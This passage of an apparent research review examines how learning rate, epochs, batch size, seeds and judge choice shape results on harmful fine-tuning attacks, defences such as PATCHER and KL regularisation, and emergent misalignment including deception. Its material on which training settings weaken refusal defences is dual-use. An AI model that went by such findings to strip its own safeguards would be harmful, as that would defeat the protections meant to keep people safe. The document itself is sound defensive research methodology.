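The paper's theory explains why longer simulated runs should help. Let σ be the relative error in the gradient that trains the defence, compared with the gradient it would need for the real harmful run. With η as the learning rate, T_train as the number of simulated steps and T_test as the number of real ones, the error has approximately this upper limit:

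σ ≤ η × [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)]

M₋ and M₊ describe how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change as the weights move, and G caps the size of one gradient relative to the other. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term, but the first remains even if the two runs are equally long. The whole limit grows with the learning rate. In the experiments, 50 simulated steps gave little protection, 300 gave much more, and further steps added little.

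The formula assumes plain gradient descent and the same learning rate in the simulated and real runs. In the main experiment, PATCHER trained against simulated runs that used AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 4. The default test used the same learning rate and batch size, but it ran longer, for 2,000 steps of full-weight training, and used different harmful examples.

The researchers then repeated the test at higher learning rates. The table shows the average harmfulness rate over AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, three sets of harmful requests. The first column is averaged over five seeds, while the other columns have no measure of chance variation.

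| | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 51.1% | 57.3% | 79.9% | 70.2% |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 64.9% | 68.3% | 77.3% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 58.3% | 82.4% | 69.7% |
| TAR | 88.1% | 89.4% | 90.4% | 80.4% |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 44.7% | 64.4% | 59.1% |

PATCHER had the lowest rate in every column, but its advantage over ordinary safety training fell from 30 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to 13 points at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers acknowledge that a moderate learning rate may weaken the defence and suggest training it against simulated runs with several learning rates.

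For most versions of the model, the harmfulness rate was lower at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ than at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The models may have become less capable of writing a complete harmful answer, but the sweep gives only harmfulness rates, so it can't confirm this. A limit on lost ability, like the one in TamperBench, would help separate damaged models from safer ones.

Batch size also changed how much PATCHER reduced harmfulness. With batches of 4, 8 and 16, the harmfulness rate was 51.1%, 37.4% and 31.9% after ordinary safety training, and 20.9%, 31.3% and 19.7% with PATCHER, which is a reduction of 30, 6 and 12 points. Most of the fall from 30 to 12 comes from the lower rate after ordinary safety training, since PATCHER's rate was almost the same at batch sizes of 4 and 16.

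PATCHER's advantage in the default test also depends heavily on the judge. The main results use Qwen3-Max. When four other models judged the default test, ordinary safety training had an average harmfulness rate of 13.5% to 21.6%, and PATCHER's was only 3 to 6 points lower. PATCHER still did best with every judge, so the ranking depends less on the choice of judge than the size of the benefit does.

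TAR's poor results may be due more to how the researchers trained it than to the method itself. They shortened its training to match the other defences' budgets. For Llama3-8B, they didn't have enough memory to train it, so they used the version released by TAR's developers, which had lower harmfulness rates than a model with ordinary safety training on two of the three benchmarks.

### Defences that act during fine-tuning

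Adaptive regularisation adds a safety penalty to the fine-tuning loss and strengthens it when the training data look dangerous. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimate the risk of each batch as a number s between 0 and 1. The estimate comes either from a judge model or from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it answers. The loss is then:

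loss = (1 − β) × loss on the training answers + β × KL divergence from the original model

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

β stays low on harmless data, where the model learns the task almost normally, but rises on harmful data and keeps the model's answers close to the original ones.

The effect of a KL penalty should depend less on the length of the run than the effect of a defence built into the starting weights. PATCHER and Booster change the weights from which harmful fine-tuning starts, but every step still trains the model towards harmful answers. If the KL penalty is strong enough, the model with the lowest possible loss still refuses harmful requests, so extra steps needn't make the model less safe.

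The results after 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples fit this expectation. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmfulness rate to 96–97% in five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The rate was 1.7% to 9.1% with adaptive regularisation and 4.3% to 14.0% with constrained SFT, which restricts changes to the first few tokens of an answer.

The harmful training examples and the test requests both came from HEx-PHI, which may exaggerate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. But Goel and colleagues also tested four other sets of requests. On HarmBench, one of these sets, the average harmfulness score was 0.85 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.10 with adaptive regularisation, so the protection isn't limited to requests from the training data.

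One test based on identity shifting left the undefended model fairly safe, so it can't show that the defence is strong. After 20 epochs on 100 examples, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a harmfulness rate of 4.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% with adaptive regularisation. In Qi's 2023 experiment, identity shifting raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate to 68%. The two experiments used different models and data, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause of the gap.

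A penalty can also fail if it doesn't cover every way misalignment can arise. With Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty, misalignment returned through internal features that the penalty didn't cover. The KL penalty studied in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* is closer to adaptive regularisation because it covers the model's answers as a whole, but it can directly constrain only the answers to prompts it is applied to.

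All these in-training defences require control over the fine-tuning process. They suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but they can't protect weights that anyone can download and train with other software. The relevant worst case therefore includes only the settings the company lets customers choose. If customers can set the number of epochs and a learning-rate multiplier, a search should cover the permitted values of both, along with the data customers might upload.

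### When fixed settings are enough

Searching over many settings takes a lot of compute. TamperBench's main comparison required about 6,700 fine-tuning runs (21 models, eight methods and 40 trials for each combination), and every run needed its own safety and ability tests. Using one fixed configuration for each combination would have required 168 runs.

In *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of safety methods for text-to-image models, safety scores fell as the learning rate rose, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. If that held generally, researchers could find the best method by testing at a single learning rate. However, image generators don't refuse requests the way chat models do, so the result needs checking on language models.

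The PATCHER sweep provides such a check. All five versions of the model ranked in the same order at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, however, Vaccine moved from fourth place to second, going from 13 points worse than ordinary safety training to 12 points better. PATCHER stayed first and TAR last throughout. A fixed setting may therefore be enough to identify a method that is far ahead or far behind, but not to rank methods with similar scores.

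A stable ranking of defences also doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. PATCHER ranked first at learning rates of both 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, but its harmfulness rate was 20.9% at one and 64.4% at the other. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know how much harm remains after the strongest plausible training, and only a search over many settings can begin to estimate that.

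A search for the most harmful run can overstate the risk for ordinary users. TamperBench picked the most harmful settings even when the training data were benign. With those settings, CRL lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, although it gave almost no protection against harmful data. But a customer with benign data tunes for accuracy on a task and has no reason to look for the most harmful run. Testing a few fixed settings that give good task accuracy would better estimate that customer's risk.

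## Repeated runs and measurement error

Suppose a model trained at one learning rate gives misaligned answers 10% of the time, and one trained at a higher rate does so 15% of the time. The learning rate may have caused the difference, but so may the seed, the choice of test questions or the judge. Rough estimates of the error from each of these sources are often larger than 5 percentage points.

### How much the seed changes a safety score

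In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a harmfulness rate varies between runs that should be equivalent. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on a same-sized sample of Alpaca, repeating each run with five seeds. Every run used LoRA, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 64 and five epochs. They had 150 checkpoints in total, including those from runs in which Llama trained on its own answers. They tested these on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and at 0.7, where it samples.

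In the most extreme case, Llama's harmfulness rate after four epochs on Dolly was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Results also varied across five tests of a single model at temperature 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Llama's average harmfulness rate was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with only one run might have concluded otherwise.

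These figures give a rough threshold for comparing single runs. Five draws from a normal distribution typically span 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.9 × √2, or 5.5 points, and must exceed about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging five seeds at each learning rate lowers the threshold to about 5 points. These thresholds are cautious because they come from the most variable case, and rates close to 0% or 100% have less room to vary.

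Some effects were much larger than the variation between seeds. Fine-tuning on either dataset substantially raised harmfulness in both models, whereas training Llama on its own answers to the same questions raised it far less. The average harmfulness rate across seeds rose or stayed level with more epochs in all four combinations of model and dataset. A small decline in one run, like the one Fraser and colleagues cite from Qi's work, could therefore be due to chance.

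The paper criticizes researchers for usually running fine-tuning experiments only once, at fixed settings, because of the cost, and for generally not exploring the learning rate. Its own experiments also kept the learning rate fixed, so they can't show whether results vary more between seeds at high learning rates. They used only one judge for refusals, so the 9-point range doesn't include disagreement between judges.

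In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which isn't a safety study, changing only the seed of a LoRA run produced variation roughly twice as large as the error bar that benchmarks usually report. The seed can also determine whether emergent misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein trained some models with two seeds, and three of these models counted as misaligned with one seed but not the other.

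### The uncertainty of a 10% misalignment rate

Many emergent misalignment experiments use the eight questions from the original study. If a model answers each one 100 times and 80 of the 800 answers are misaligned, its misalignment rate is 10%. Treating the answers as independent gives this standard error:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 800) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 7.9% to 12.1%.

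But answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, and Zhang and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as uneven across questions. Suppose the rates on the eight questions are 40%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 3%, 2%, 0% and 0%. Their average is still 10%, but half of the misaligned answers come from one question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the average score on each question when a model answers it several times:

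standard deviation of the eight rates ÷ √8 = 13.8 ÷ 2.83 ≈ 4.9 percentage points

The interval now runs from 0.4% to 19.6%, which is still too narrow because the factor 1.96 assumes many questions. The correct factor for eight questions is about 2.4, which would put the lower end below zero, a sign that eight questions are too few for the formula. The 800 answers give about as much precision as 38 independent ones. The standard error grows more here than in the ordinary benchmarks that Miller examined, where allowing for related questions made it up to three times as large.

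Collecting 1,000 answers to each question instead of 100 would reduce the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.8 points, because nearly all of it comes from differences between the questions. Using 48 questions that varied as much as these would reduce it to 2.0 points.

The larger error applies to claims about how the model answers questions of this kind in general. If a researcher claims only that the model gives misaligned answers to these eight questions 10% of the time, the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

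Testing models trained at two learning rates on the same questions removes some of the uncertainty in the comparison, because a question that draws many bad answers from one model often draws many from the other. The invented bad-answer rates below show how this works.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
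| Higher learning rate | 58% | 30% | 16% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Difference (points) | 18 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If all 1,600 answers were independent, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of 1.6 points and look highly significant. If each model had answered a different set of eight questions, the standard error would be 8.6 points. A paired analysis (Miller's term), which uses the differences in the last row, gives a standard error of 2.2 points. With the factor for eight questions, the confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 10.2 points, so the difference is not quite significant.

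That calculation still treats each learning rate as if it always produced the same model. To include chance variation between training runs, the experimenter adds another term:

(total standard error)² ≈ (standard error from the questions)² + (standard deviation between seeds)² × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of seeds at the two learning rates. With one seed each and the between-seed standard deviation of 3.9 points estimated from Fraser's Llama runs, the standard error rises from 2.2 to about 5.9 points, which is larger than the 5-point difference. Misalignment rates near 10% may vary less between seeds than harmfulness rates near 78%, but researchers can only find out by training with several seeds, because adding questions doesn't measure that variation.

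### The judge and its prompt

In *Position*, Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers and found misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether an answer scored exactly at a cut-off counts. The cut-off rule probably matters because judges tend to give round numbers, so many answers can land exactly on a cut-off such as 30. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, made the results less sensitive to this rule.

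The largest of these rates is 3.5 times the smallest, although they all come from the same model answers. Readers can therefore learn little about the effect of learning rate by comparing misalignment rates from two papers, unless both teams scored answers in the same way.

*Position* also criticises the wording of the standard judge prompt, which many teams copied from the original experiment. The prompt tells the judge that the person asking is worried the model might be harmful, and ends by stressing that the judge should miss no harmful case. These leading phrases might push the judge towards low alignment scores. The criticism is plausible, but the re-scoring test doesn't show how much the wording matters, because it varied the judge, the cut-off rule and the way of combining scores.

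A biased judge doesn't necessarily create a false difference between two learning rates. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies misalignment caused by examples in the prompt rather than by fine-tuning, and compares its judge with human labels on 320 answers. The judge caught 85.1% of the answers that people called misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. If p is the true rate, a judge with these error rates would measure:

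measured rate = 0.851 p + 0.011 (1 − p)

True rates of 10% and 15% would be measured as 9.5% and 13.7%, which shrinks the difference from 5 percentage points to 4.2. The relative error is larger at very low rates, where a true rate of 1% would be measured as 1.9%.

A comparison may also hold when the cut-off changes. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the cut-off between 50 and 90 changed the misalignment rates, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same across four models and three tasks. A sweep can mislead if the judge's errors depend on the setting being varied. For example, if a high learning rate makes answers ramble and the judge marks rambling answers as misaligned, the measured misalignment rate will rise even if the model's values haven't changed.

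Low misalignment rates also need a comparison with harmless training. Gupta's two harmless preference datasets gave rates of about 5%, and the 1.4-point gap between them isn't significant, since its standard error is about 1 point even if all answers are independent. Another team had measured 4.01% after training on insecure code. A rise to 5% at a higher learning rate could therefore come from any unusual training data, even if its answers aren't bad.

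### Models with the same rate can behave differently

Domingues and colleagues designed their eight-behaviour benchmark, EMERGE, partly because a single rate can't show which behaviours have changed. It has 3,202 test items, separate scoring instructions for each behaviour, and two judges from different companies. They compared EMERGE's results with the rate on the original eight questions for all 104 combinations of model and dataset.

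The simple rate was a good guide to the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84) but a much poorer one to individual behaviours. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with matching rates, the behaviour that differed most within each pair differed by a median of 0.28 on the benchmark's scale, where 1 is the largest possible rise. Testing the same model on different samples of items gave a difference of only 0.07. The large differences between models were most often in deception.

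Two learning rates could therefore give the same misalignment rate but produce models with different faults. EMERGE used one learning rate throughout, so it didn't test this. The gap between behaviours was smaller among models with high misalignment rates, perhaps because their scores were all near the maximum.

EMERGE also used only one seed per combination. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test items, so they don't include variation between training runs, as Domingues and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, the interval for Gemma-3-12B is 0.213 to 0.225, which puts it below Qwen3-8B at 0.236, but another seed could easily reverse that order. The seed is less likely to explain all of the 0.28 difference between models with matching rates, but it may explain part of it.

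### Errors that more seeds do not remove

Averaging over seeds reduces random error, but a flaw in the training data affects every run in the same direction. Rao and colleagues found such a flaw in their own experiment. The safe answers were longer, which largely explained why realignment had seemed instant and lasting. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

Repeating the experiment with ten seeds but the same answers of unequal length would probably have produced the same false result each time, and the small error bar would have made it look reliable. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so equal numbers of steps may not have meant equal amounts of training, although the team didn't test this explanation. The same problem can affect comparisons of epochs or batch sizes between two datasets.

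Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Their results on how quickly and permanently the model realigned support this, but training on risky advice still misaligned the original model. They tested only one model, with 50 answers to each of the eight original questions, and report no repeats with new seeds. Small differences between their checkpoints are therefore well within the error calculated above.

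### Which effects of training settings exceed the error

The threshold of about 11 points for single runs separates the reported effects fairly well if the same team trained and scored both models. The table applies this threshold to results from earlier sections.

| Change in setting | Reported result | Larger than the error? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 epochs of identity shifting, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.3% to 87.3% harmful | Yes |
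| LoRA learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, undefended Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% to 67.5% harmful | Yes |
| Batch size from 4 to 16, undefended Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1% to 31.9% harmful | Probably |
| 5 to 20 epochs on maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% to 14.5% harmful | Probably |
| 1 to 3 epochs of on-policy distillation, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% to 42.2% misaligned | Probably |
| Learning rate cut to 3% of the default, GPT-4o | Alignment gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points | Uncertain |
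| 5 to 10 epochs of identity shifting, Llama-2-7b-Chat | 72.1% to 68.2% harmful | No |
| 1 to 3 epochs of supervised fine-tuning with a misaligned teacher | 31.9% to 33.5% misaligned | No |
| Learning-rate schedule, Qwen2.5-32B, 320 questions | At most 2.14 points out of 100 | No |

The batch-size effect exceeds the threshold, but chance alone may shift results in the same experiment by about 10 points between runs. With the PATCHER defence, the harmfulness rate rose by about that much at the middle batch size and then fell back. Batch size could in principle cause this pattern, but so could chance.

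The rise on maths problems is below 11 points, but it starts from a low rate, where runs probably vary less. Lyu and colleagues also found an effect in the same direction with three seeds. The on-policy result is an average over 12 misaligned teachers, which removes much of the chance variation in single runs.

The GPT-4o result is harder to judge. Lowering the learning rate reduced GPT-4o's alignment gap by 1.82 points (76.5%), but DeepSeek-V3.1's gap differed by 1.36 points between two seeds at the same settings. GPT-4o may vary less, but Schreiber and Goldstein would need several runs at both learning rates to show that the reduction is that large.

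Consistent results across models and tasks can partly make up for not repeating runs with different seeds. In *DataRx*, for example, the higher learning rate reduced safety for every model and on most tasks. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but is unlikely to explain so many in the same direction. The evidence that a much higher learning rate weakens refusals is therefore strong, although the exact size of the effect in any one model is uncertain.

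## How to report and compare results

A difference between two misalignment rates can be larger than chance would explain and still be misleading, because the training settings may have caused it. This risk is greatest when researchers compare datasets, model sizes or training methods, since the same settings can train one model much more strongly than the other.

### Where equal settings give unequal training

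Zhang and colleagues argue that many claims about which narrow datasets cause the most misalignment overlook settings as simple as the learning rate. Using the same training settings for every dataset solves only part of this problem. Domingues and colleagues trained every model for one epoch and used only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, which made a weak result less likely to come from too little data, but one epoch still takes more steps on a larger dataset.

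Datasets of equal size can also differ in how easily a model fits them. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, which kept the meaning but probably changed how predictable the answers were. The two formats may therefore not have trained the model to the same extent.

Comparisons between LoRA and full-weight training have a similar weakness if both use the same learning rate, because LoRA usually needs a higher one. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA preserved the safety of image generators better than full-weight training did for most of the more robust safety methods. Both kinds of training had the same compute budget, but that doesn't ensure that they taught the model equally much. Tuning the learning rate separately for each and comparing safety at equal performance on the new images would be a stronger test.

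### Model size and learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment, but it may partly reflect how strongly they trained each model. They gave all 12 open models the same number of steps, batch size and LoRA settings, but chose each model's learning rate by "established scaling heuristics" and don't list the rates. The correlation would overstate the effect of size if this rule trained small models too weakly, and understate it if it trained large models too weakly. This is an inference from the design, and the paper doesn't show that the rule favoured small or large models. GPT-4o, the thirteenth model, also differs because OpenAI's service trained it at an undisclosed learning rate.

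The study measures task progress at each checkpoint relative to the same model's final score, so every model ends at 100%, whether it learned to write insecure code nearly always or only sometimes. This measure can't show whether the small models learned the task as well as the large ones, but the final code-security scores of all 12 models would.

The medical experiment is some evidence that undertraining is not the whole explanation. Bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models, so if the learning rates were similar, even the small models received enough training to change their behaviour.

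The correlation also depends on a few very large models. Recalculating it from the gaps listed for each model gives 0.79, somewhat above the published figure. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o might account for the result, but without those two the recalculated correlation is still 0.68. Leaving out DeepSeek-V3.1-Base as well lowers it to 0.51, which is not significant with ten models.

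Other evidence suggests that the same number of examples affects large and small models by different amounts. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports how many safety examples it took to correct faults in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. On the fitted trend, a model with ten times as many weights needed about 9% as many examples to reach the target for truthfulness, and about 30% as many for risky dispositions. If bad examples work the same way, which the study didn't test, 5,400 of them would change a large model more than a small one, even if each were trained at a well-chosen learning rate.

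Large models' faster learning distorts the comparison for some questions but not others. If a developer has a fixed dataset and wants to know which model will end up misaligned, faster learning is part of the answer. But a researcher who asks whether large models generalise bad behaviour more widely needs to compare models that have learned the narrow task equally well.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment among eight models with 4 to 70 billion weights. Ministral-3-14B changed most, and the 4-billion and 12-billion Gemma-3 models had nearly identical scores. The two most recently released models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, changed least. However, they used one learning rate for every model, so their results also depend on how well that rate suited each model. They tested none of the models above 200 billion weights in which Schreiber and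 Goldstein found consistent misalignment.

Earlier results on model size that Schreiber and Goldstein cite also conflict. Dickson found that among models with 1 to 32 billion weights, larger ones tended to be less misaligned, though the trend wasn't significant. Chua and colleagues found a misalignment rate of about 42% for Qwen3-32B after training on medical data, compared with 0–9% for the 8-billion-weight version.

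An effect of model size is therefore plausible, but nobody has separated it from the effect of training strength. A direct test would train several sizes of model from one family, each at a range of learning rates, and compare misalignment at equal task scores.

### A ranking that reverses

In this invented example, which of two datasets looks worse depends on the training settings. A team fine-tunes copies of one model on either bad tax advice or bad car-repair advice, using three learning rates for each. The task score is the share of new questions on the trained subject that the model answers with the kind of bad advice it was trained on. Held-out loss is the loss on examples the model didn't train on, and the last column is the relative fall in a general-ability score. Each figure is an average over enough seeds that the differences are real.

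| Data | Learning rate | Misalignment rate | Held-out loss | Task score | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 1.20 | 70% | 1% |
| Tax | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% | 1.00 | 92% | 3% |
| Tax | 10⁻⁴ | 20% | 0.90 | 94% | 6% |
| Car repair | 10⁻⁵ | 4% | 1.50 | 45% | 1% |
| Car repair | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 1.20 | 78% | 4% |
| Car repair | 10⁻⁴ | 34% | 1.00 | 93% | 13% |

The tax data cause harm at a low learning rate, but the harm levels off as the rate rises. The car-repair data need a higher rate to take effect but eventually cause more harm. Four common protocols for choosing the settings lead to different conclusions.

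| Protocol | Tax | Car repair | Worse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe at 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 4% | Tax |
| Fixed recipe at 10⁻⁴ | 20% | 34% | Car repair |
| Tuned for the task (lowest rate with a task score of at least 90%) | 18% | 34% | Car repair |
| Worst case with at most 10% of ability lost | 20% | 17% | Tax |
| Equal held-out loss of 1.20 | 12% | 17% | Car repair |

### What each protocol can answer

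A **fixed recipe** shows what each dataset does under one exact set of training settings. It works well for comparing bad answers with good answers to the same prompts, and researchers can't pick settings that favour one side. Domingues and colleagues used it this way, training each control model with the same configuration and seed as its misaligned counterpart. But in the example, a team that fixes the learning rate at 10⁻⁵ reaches the opposite conclusion from one that fixes it at 10⁻⁴, and neither would know that its conclusion depended on the rate.

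Researchers can choose the settings that give each dataset its best task score, without looking at misalignment. The misalignment they then measure estimates what a competent developer would end up with. Comparisons are fair only if every dataset, model or training method gets the same number of tuning runs over an equally wide range of settings.

The result also depends on the required task score. If the team required 75% instead of 90%, it would train on the car-repair data at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The misalignment rates would be 18% and 17%, so the datasets would look almost equally harmful.

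**The worst case over a search** estimates how much damage a dataset could do at any setting that leaves the model useful. The result depends on the ability limit the researchers choose. With a limit of 15% instead of 10%, the highest car-repair rate would count and the ranking would reverse. More trials give more chances of a high score, so both sides need the same number of trials. Rerunning the worst setting with new seeds helps show how much of its score was luck.

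Comparing runs at **equal training loss** tests whether one causes more misalignment than another when both fit the data equally well. This suited Zhang and colleagues' comparison of schedules because the model and data stayed the same. Models trained on different datasets can reach the same loss without learning the same amount.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 1.60 on the tax data and 2.40 on the car-repair data. When both losses reach 1.20, the loss on the tax data has fallen by 25% and the loss on the car-repair data by 50%. If we instead compare the models after each loss has fallen by 37.5%, the misalignment rates are 18% for tax and 4% for car repair, which reverses the ranking again. An equal relative fall isn't a reliable measure of equal learning either, since part of the fall may come from learning the length and style of the answers.

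Loss is also hard to compare across model families. They split text into tokens differently, so the average loss per token covers different amounts of text. Task scores are easier to interpret if the test questions for each dataset are about equally hard.

A paper can use any of these protocols if its conclusion answers the same question as the protocol. To claim that one dataset is worse in general, researchers would need to find that it causes more misalignment at every learning rate, or at every level of task performance. The invented datasets wouldn't support this claim, since their curves cross.

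### A minimum report

To interpret a result, a reader needs to know how strongly the training could have changed the model, how much the model learned, and how much the measurement could vary by chance.

| What to report | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate and schedule | The peak alone can be twice the average rate |
| Number of examples, epochs and steps | One epoch can mean one step or thousands |
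| Examples per update, including accumulated batches | The batch size set in the software may be only a fraction of the real one |
| Full-weight training or LoRA, with rank, alpha and form of scaling | The same learning rate changes the model by different amounts |
| Training and held-out loss, at the start and end | Together they show how closely the model fits the data and whether it memorised them |
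| Score on the trained task | Low misalignment may mean only that the model learned little |
| Share of incoherent answers, and general ability | A damaged model can look safer or more harmful than it is |
| Results of a control run on harmless data | Any fine-tuning can cause some misbehaviour |
| Number of seeds and the spread between them | A single run can't show chance variation |
| Results at several learning rates | One number can't show whether the effect is rising, level or falling |

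The control data should have the same prompts as the harmful data. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, insecure code is the only dataset without such a control. Insecure code is usually compared with secure code, but the two datasets share fewer than 5% of their prompts, so some of the difference in results could come from the prompts. The dataset in which users openly ask for insecure code for teaching is a useful additional control. The control run should also use the same settings as the harmful run, because a higher learning rate can make harmless data more damaging too.

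The task score matters most when an experiment finds no effect. Domingues and colleagues report that their adapters for Qwen3.8-27B converged and were active during testing, yet the model's misalignment rate rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Convergence only shows that the loss stopped falling, so the model may still not have learned to give the bad answers. For two datasets that directly teach sycophancy and hallucination, their benchmark provides a better check by scoring the trained behaviour separately from the emergent ones, which shows whether the training worked.

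Researchers should also say how they chose the training settings. If a team raised the learning rate until misalignment appeared, the result at the final rate shows that the model can become misaligned but not how easily. Listing the earlier attempts, including those with no effect, would give readers that information without any extra training.

*Position* gives the most relevant published advice. It recommends measuring general ability, adding controls that could reveal false positives, and choosing the number of runs based on the size of the claimed effect. It also recommends varying design choices and reporting the full spread of results. The choices it names are prompt wording, model size and sampling temperature, but the same reasoning applies to learning rate, epochs and batch size.

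The paper also sets different evidence requirements for different kinds of claim. A behavioural claim describes how often a model does something in a given setting, under a given scoring method. For a fine-tuned model, that description should include the training settings. A claim that one dataset's content causes more misalignment than another's is causal, so it requires tests of other explanations, including stronger training.

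In response to the objection that strict standards could delay reports of serious risks, *Position* argues that preliminary evidence can justify monitoring and further study, as long as researchers describe it as preliminary. By that standard, a single run with a good control is enough to publish the discovery of a new effect, but ranking datasets or models requires results at several learning rates.

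### The cost of a sweep

Training at 5 learning rates for 3 lengths with 3 seeds takes 45 runs. If the lengths are one, two and three epochs, these runs add up to 90 epochs.

Checkpoints can replace the shorter runs if the learning rate is constant. After its first and second epochs, a three-epoch run then produces the same models as separate one-epoch and two-epoch runs would, provided that the seed, the order of the examples and any warm-up steps are the same. Only the 15 three-epoch runs are needed, for a total of 45 epochs of training.

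With a decaying schedule, a checkpoint from a long run isn't equivalent to the final model of a shorter run. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it to zero only in the last tenth. They train one long run at the constant rate, save its weights and the optimiser's running averages at 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 epochs, and continue from these points with a falling rate for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 epochs respectively. Each final model is the same as one from a separate run with that schedule. The whole sweep takes 49.5 epochs, 10% more than with a constant rate.

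Using checkpoints doesn't reduce the amount of testing, since the team must still score 45 models. Fraser and colleagues needed 30 training runs for their 150 checkpoints, but they collected 432 sets of answers to 440 requests, about 190,000 answers in total. When testing is most of the work, experimenters can reduce the total more by starting with one seed per learning rate and adding seeds only where the result changes quickly or the ranking is close.

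Repeating all 15 long runs on harmless data as a control would double the training, but running the control at only the lowest, middle and highest learning rates, with three seeds each, adds only 9 runs.

Even so, a full sweep for every combination of model and dataset would take too much compute in a large benchmark. Domingues and colleagues tested 104 combinations with one run each, and cite the compute required as a reason for not trying more seeds and configurations. Fifteen runs per combination would have meant 1,560 runs, before any controls. A sweep on a few combinations, such as a strongly affected model and an unaffected one, each trained on two contrasting datasets, would take far less compute and still test whether the fixed recipe distorts the ranking.

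### When one setting is enough

The best argument against requiring sweeps is that some results stay stable over a wide range of learning rates, as in the experiments with misaligned teacher models and Alam and colleagues' ranking of safety methods. If most experiments behaved this way, sweeps would waste a lot of compute.

However, the researchers could see this stability only because they had tried several learning rates. In other comparisons, such as the PATCHER experiments, the ranking changed with the learning rate. Even if one model gives similar results across a range of rates, another may not, because its plateau can begin at a different rate.

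A team can check whether its ranking depends on the learning rate by repeating the comparison at about a third of the chosen rate and at three times the chosen rate, which takes only two extra runs per dataset. If the ranking stays the same and the differences are large compared with the variation between seeds, a fixed recipe is probably adequate for that comparison. If the ranking changes, the team needs a wider sweep.

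### Publishing the most damaging settings

A full report of a sweep also shows which settings did the most damage. This usually adds little to what an attacker already knows. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with ordinary settings, and anyone who can train a model's weights can run a small search. Leaving out the learning rate would do little to stop such an attacker, but it would prevent other researchers from checking the result.

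Researchers have more reason to withhold details when a search finds an unusual configuration that defeats the defence in a widely used model, especially if typical settings don't defeat it. They could publish the ranges they searched, the results at typical settings and the worst score, and give the exact configuration only to the defence's developers and to teams that want to verify the result. If the weakness is in a commercial fine-tuning service, telling the company first would let it restrict the permitted settings before publication.

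If a paper withholds the configuration that produced its worst score, outside readers would have to trust that score or repeat the search, and developers of new defences might not know which configuration to test against. Withholding therefore makes most sense for a limited time and for a specific configuration. The paper can still report the settings of the ordinary runs, the controls and the rest of the learning-rate curve in full.
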